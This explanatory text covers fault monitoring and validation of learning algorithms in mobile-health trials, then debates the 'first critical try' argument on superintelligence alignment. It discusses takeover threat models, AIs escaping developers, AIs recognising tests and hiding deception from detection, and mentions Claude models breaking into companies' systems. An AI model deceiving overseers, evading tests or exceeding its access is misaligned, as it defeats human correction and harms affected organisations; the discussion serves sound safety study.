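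The designers of Oralytics decided in advance how to handle software failures, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Every morning the system made a schedule for all of each person's remaining days, which the phone could follow if it lost contact. If the system couldn't make a schedule from what it had learned, it chose each prompt by a coin toss. If data arrived damaged, it stored them but didn't learn from them. The trial used all three measures. The algorithm's server went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 people, and their phones kept using the last schedule.

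In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of Oralytics and MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. They sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults harm participants or spoil the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones only need a written record. Automatic emails reported many of the faults, and staff checked a dashboard or their inbox every day.

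The monitoring mostly caught ordinary software trouble. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had timed out before receiving its output and sent out blank schedules. On the first day of MiWaves, one participant got the prompts meant for another. The checks for too many or too few prompts, and for probabilities outside the permitted range, found nothing in either trial. Some checks would also have come too late, since nobody can tell that a person has had too many prompts in a week until the week is nearly over. Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault ruined the data of seven of the 79 Oralytics participants.

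These checks don't test whether the algorithm is learning the right thing. Trella and colleagues explicitly exclude bad starting assumptions and changing conditions from their definition of a learning fault. They write in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) that an online algorithm can be validated only after the trial has ended.

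### Was the learning real?

Chance alone can make an algorithm that chooses randomly appear to have learned something. In HeartSteps, the algorithm came to favour one action almost all the time for 18 of the 63 people with enough data. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked how often that would happen if the suggestions had no effect.

They fitted a model to each person's step counts, removed the effect of the suggestions from it, and reran the algorithm 500 times for everyone. Each rerun kept the person's recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in their activity, so the reruns differed mainly in the algorithm's random choices. About 20% of these simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18. By that measure, the apparent personalization could easily have been chance.

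But for 17 of the 18 people, the algorithm had come to favour sending suggestions, and none of the 500 imaginary trials had as many as 17 such people. In those trials, chance more often led the algorithm to favour not sending. Ghosh and colleagues examined the two directions separately after the combined result, which calls for some caution, but a count that never occurs in 500 trials is still good evidence after allowing for two or three comparisons. They also found that the algorithm had probably learned to respond to where people were and how regular their activity was. Its apparent response to how much people used the app looked like chance, though the designers had expected that information to be useful.

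Trella and colleagues did the same for Oralytics in 16 kinds of situation. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for people who had been brushing badly and had received few prompts, and the reruns suggested that this effect was real. It also seemed to have learned that a prompt helps in the morning for bad brushers who had received more prompts, but the reruns without any effect produced nearly the same pattern.

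These reruns use imagined repetitions, which the prequential principle avoids, and they rely on a model fitted to the same single run. They also need an algorithm that chooses at random and a full record of its choices. Oralytics saved the probability behind every decision and the seeds of its random processes. A controller that always takes the action it estimates to be best would have no random choices to redraw.

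Random choices do little harm when the worst outcome is an unwanted reminder. HeartSteps had to send a suggestion at least 20% of the time, even when the algorithm expected it to do no good. Engineers would not let a heating controller fully open the gas valve that often just to keep the data informative. They could randomise among settings they already know to be safe, but they would then learn mostly about those settings.

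The health researchers can also use findings from one trial in another. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes using data from one HeartSteps trial, which randomized each activity suggestion, to build the simulator and set the priors for the next trial.

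## The argument that superhuman AI allows only one critical try

Health researchers can run another trial after a bad one, so they can use each trial to improve the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, argues that developers of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, will not be able to try again after a bad attempt. In a 2022 list of difficulties, he wrote that they must succeed on the "first critical try".

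His argument concerns *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can observe a failure of alignment and correct it. Once a system could kill everyone or take permanent control, a bad enough failure leaves no one able to correct it. People must therefore learn how to keep that system safe by working on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the two periods Before and After in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

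They compare the problem to choosing a dictator. If you make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position, the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job. His good behaviour in the test therefore tells you little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI developers can fool is less capable than the kind they worry about, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one. Developers might also learn to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and nobody could have tested the theory on an AI that was really able to take over. Tests in simulated worlds have the same weakness.

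A theory can have an excellent record and still fail in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newtonian mechanics could cite a huge number of correct predictions, but the theory breaks down near the speed of light. One of the few warnings would be a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, and a regulator would have to refuse permission because of that discrepancy.

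The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant AI. If developers rely on several superintelligences to police one another, that arrangement also has to work the first time. The argument also doesn't assume total ignorance. Unlike the agent in Heaven or Hell, which knows nothing that could help it choose, AI developers will have plenty of evidence from weaker systems, so much depends on how well that evidence applies to superhuman ones.

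### Four historical cases

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses historical disasters to argue that tests, experience and a means of repair can all fail to give a project a second try. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry involved and had flown other probes. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth can reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Earlier probes were different machines on different missions,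 so nobody could treat this flight as another sample from the same distribution.

The case shows that tests can miss a fault that takes a long time to develop, even when the science is well understood. It doesn't show that the fault was impossible to foresee. A commenter on the essay observed that more work on the valve might have saved the probe, although the engineers couldn't have known that this was the part to worry about.

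The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio so that engineers could fix problems after launch. On November 11, 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Testing the update on a copy of the lander on Earth might have exposed the mistake, but the engineers were short of time, because a fully drained battery would also have ended the mission. The radio link let engineers correct errors only if the antenna still pointed the right way. The owner of a heating controller would have the same problem if the only off switch worked through a network that the controller could reconfigure.

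The Maginot Line is an example of preparing for the wrong attack. From 1929, France fortified much of its border but left the forested Ardennes lightly defended. Its commanders expected a German army to take at least three days to cross the forest, and more likely a week, giving them time to move troops there. In May 1940, the Germans crossed faster than that, protected by their air force, and France fell. French war games had suggested that such an attack might work, but the high command dismissed them.

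A commenter who cited military historians also objected that the Line did its job, which was to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French army would fight one decisive battle. France then lost that battle. On this account France failed in the battle rather than in building the Line, but Yudkowsky's main point survives, because France could not go back and prepare again using what it learned in May 1940.

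A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a test of its backup cooling. Reactors of the same design, the RBMK, had already run for many years. Like the 299 cool days of the heating controller that later overheats its tanks, those years gave little evidence about the unusual state the reactor was in that night.

However, according to a commenter familiar with Russian nuclear engineering, at least two people had already described in classified reports how an RBMK could explode in exactly those circumstances. The authorities thought the repair too expensive, so the manuals included a rule that operators should avoid the dangerous conditions. But to follow that rule, operators needed a number that came from a computer in a separate building and wasn't displayed in the control room. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence that institutions leave known dangers in place than that complex systems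 fail in ways nobody can predict. Engineers also made the repair to the surviving reactors after 1986, whereas Yudkowsky argues that a failure of superintelligence would leave nobody to make repairs.

Another commenter described the cases in terms of control theory, in which a system is lost when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. Mars Observer had no sensor that could detect the vapour, so nobody knew there was anything to correct.

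### One-shot attempts that worked

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers the moon landing as a counterexample in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He argues that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time because they have learned enough from similar situations with lower stakes. For example, two months before the first landing, Apollo 10 took a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Yudkowsky's own example of Viking 1 also includes a success, since the spacecraft had only one try at landing on Mars and landed safely.

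Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have a solid understanding of what they are doing, but think that AI researchers lack that understanding. The moon landing relied on Newtonian mechanics, which would have ruined the interstellar delivery but was accurate enough for a trip to the Moon because the speeds were low. To know this in advance, someone had to know which differences between the Earth and space mattered.

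A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Germany also had only one try in May 1940, and its attack worked. In a war, both sides usually get one try and one of them often wins, so having one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. But it does remove some of the advantage of being better. A chess player with a 70% chance of winning each game, with no draws, has an 84% chance of winning a best-of-five match.

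The same commenter argued that the difficulty must come instead from differences between the tests and the real event or from the task itself. Winning a war only requires making fewer mistakes than the enemy, while a space probe can fail with no enemy. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that aligning superintelligence is hard, but noted that the essay contains little explanation of why.

An AI that tried to take over might also have only one try. If it failed, people could catch it, study it and perhaps change how they build its successors. But another AI could try later, whereas people could not recover from a successful takeover. If ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. People would have to learn enough from the early attempts to make the later ones much less likely to succeed.

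We can't tell from these examples how often one-shot projects fail. Yudkowsky picked his four cases because they ended badly, and he could have found four famous disasters whether such projects fail 1% of the time or 90%. The moon landing, likewise, was picked because it succeeded. A few cases can show that a certain kind of failure happens, such as an update that destroys the means of sending updates. To estimate a rate, we would need a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

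A former aerospace engineer came closer to this in the comments. Roughly half of the *cubesats* (small satellites built from standard parts) launched up to about 2009 either never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the engineer attributes mostly to serious companies that launched many copies of one design, and to suppliers whose parts had already flown. This is reasonable evidence that beginners often fail when they can't repair their work, and that repetition helps a lot. It doesn't give a failure rate for superintelligence, which is a very different kind of project.

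Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that nobody in history has done anything like aligning superintelligence correctly on the first try. The four cases can't establish this. He needs separate arguments that the problem is unusually hard, most of which he gives elsewhere.

### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common. Your action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if you act on that assumption and its being false would lead to an unacceptable failure. For instance, when you drink from a new bottle of water, you bet your life that it doesn't contain a deadly poison. You couldn't learn from being wrong, but you needn't worry because poison is so unlikely. The same is true of a small experiment near a supervolcano if there is good reason to think it can't cause an eruption. We therefore need to know the probability of failure to judge whether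 a critical try is dangerous.

By this definition, a worldwide ban on advanced AI could be a critical try too. One commenter worried that careful companies would stop work, the ban would fail, and a worse developer would build advanced AI first.

Another commenter asked whether "one-shot" adds anything to "extinction risk", since extinction is always irreversible. One reply was that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent another try. If astronomers spot an asteroid ten years before it hits, people may have time to send several missions to deflect it, and the main constraint is the deadline. But if they build a shield close to the Earth, they can't see whether it works until the asteroid arrives, when it is too late to build another.

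Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added that being a "first" try is a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have made the trip is hardly one.

Carlsmith places the critical try at the point where AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, human survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. He distinguishes four types of advantage, each with its own first critical try.

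| Type | How AI could take over | Can people avoid giving AI this advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could do it alone | Perhaps, if no agent gets too far ahead of everyone else |
| Coordination | Several agents could do it together and are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need AI agents to guard against other AI agents |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
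| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to respond to each one |

The second type is hard to avoid because defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender. Perhaps no single agent could then take over, but all of them together could. Carlsmith suggests limiting how agents communicate, and relying where possible on AI that doesn't act on its own or on tools that people can check for themselves. He thinks preventing coordination will be difficult once agents are highly superintelligent and work in ways people can't follow.

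Agents could also act at the same time without planning to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's rebellion might encourage others to join. If two agents escape from their developers six months apart, people have a much better chance of dealing with the first before the second gets going than if the escapes are a few days apart.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, which would avoid the first kind of critical try. He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is happening, and that a more powerful AI may bring another one later.

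### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects to learn a lot from them. For example, researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet.

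Christiano thinks the lack of a second try is a bigger problem for institutions than for science. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of Christiano's reply and wrote that the phrase "first critical try" downplays the importance of trial and error on weaker systems.

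In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever saying that people could learn nothing. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed much sooner without the experience of earlier probes, but that this experience still wasn't enough. The 2022 list also says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. One of his defenders argued that the question had always been whether people would learn *enough*, and that critics kept responding as if it were whether they would learn *anything*.

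This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is right about how much we can learn from weaker systems. Another commenter reread the 2022 list and found Christiano's summary only mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate, because the list is so pessimistic on this point.

In Marks's own view, each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. Work beforehand with weaker AI systems can lower that probability substantially. This work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences, and getting the weaker systems to do useful research. He argues that the progression ends after a limited number of levels, either in catastrophe or with AI systems that can safely handle what comes next.

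If p_i is the probability of catastrophe at level i, given that people have survived all the earlier levels, their chance of getting through n levels is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With five levels and a 10% risk at each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 59%. If preparation lowers the risk at each level to 2%, the chance rises to about 90%. If there were infinitely many levels, even risks that shrank as 1/n would add up without limit, and catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

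Yudkowsky could accept this formula and still think that preparation only lowers the risk from 95% to 90%. People would have learned something but would still very likely die. Marks said that the essay hadn't changed his mind because it doesn't address how much preparation helps. A review in Lawfare similarly criticizes the book for leaving questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

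### How far the evidence carries over

A commenter on the essay gave an example in which careful small steps don't help. If you worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, you could first test one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. But if ignition happens only above some threshold, the successful small tests don't make the test that crosses it any safer. To learn from them, you need a theory that connects measurements at low yields to what happens at high ones.

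Others thought the claim of a sharp break between earlier and later AI needs a better argument. One cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which suggests that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases.

Part of the dispute is over how many failed assumptions a safety method can survive. Suppose a method relies on 20 assumptions, each with an independent 95% chance of still holding for superintelligence. If the method needs all of them, it has a 36% chance of working. At 99% each, the chance is 82%. Two people who roughly agree about every assumption can therefore disagree widely about whether the method will work. A method that has backups and can survive a few failed assumptions would do much better in both cases.

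Mathematics could reduce the number of assumptions people have to take on trust, although Yudkowsky says it can't prove in advance that a real AI is safe. A commenter who agreed that mathematics alone isn't enough compared the problem to cryptography. A cryptographic proof shows that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, and engineers then have to make sure they do. The guarantees for learning agents with a mentor work the same way.

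Christiano also expects the change to be gradual. Developers will keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable, so they won't have to rely on lessons from very weak AI when they build very strong AI. He argues that by the time an AI could easily overpower humanity with exotic technology, weaker ones will have either greatly advanced human research or killed people in more ordinary ways.

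Yudkowsky replies that the German army also crossed the border one battalion at a time, and France still couldn't rebuild its defences between the first and the second. Gradual change helps only if people have time to learn from each step before the next. Christiano himself doesn't expect much time between weak and very strong AI, and thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. Kokotajlo doubts that companies would use the time they had. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, the AI systems warned that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the people playing chief executives told them to go ahead anyway.

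Evidence from tests carries over to real use even less well if an AI can recognise tests, which a valve can't do. Kokotajlo compares this to a space capsule whose software contains a setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are on board. The setting affects many other parts of the program, and no one can read the code.

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky also argues that if deception turns up about midway among the alignment problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear when AI may already be hiding things. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, if they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the later problems, and if they succeed, they can study the rest.

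This is a good answer as long as researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Suppose their tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour and find it in 9% of trials, so the true rate is 10%. After more training, they find it in only 1% of trials. If the tests still catch 90%, the true rate has dropped to about 1%. But if the AI has learned to avoid detection and the tests now catch only 10%, the true rate is still 10%.

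The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems partly support both sides. The models were far too weak to threaten humanity, and researchers could study their failures, but Anthropic's earlier tests had not revealed that these failures were coming. The gap between those tests and the exercises that went wrong was surely much smaller than the gap Yudkowsky has in mind.

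A commenter argued that people could survive alignment failures and try again if those failures usually look more like cheating on a task or applying a lesson clumsily than like scheming, a hidden attempt to gain power. On this view, whether there is only one critical try depends largely on how likely a failure is to involve scheming.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers can run realistic tests that the AI doesn't recognise as tests, which makes the try less of a first, and they can add monitoring and backups that limit the damage, which makes it less critical. Tools for reading an AI's internal states could help developers catch a problem before it is too late. One sceptic replied that a company that caught a problem this way would carry on anyway for fear of being overtaken by a competitor.

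Kokotajlo guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of success if they faced one critical try with an ordinary amount of overoptimism. He expects several tries, and with those odds the chance of failing at least one of two would be 56%. He puts the chance that companies lose control of their AI at 80% or 90% if they carry on as planned, after also allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, the race between companies. His overall estimate of doom is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.
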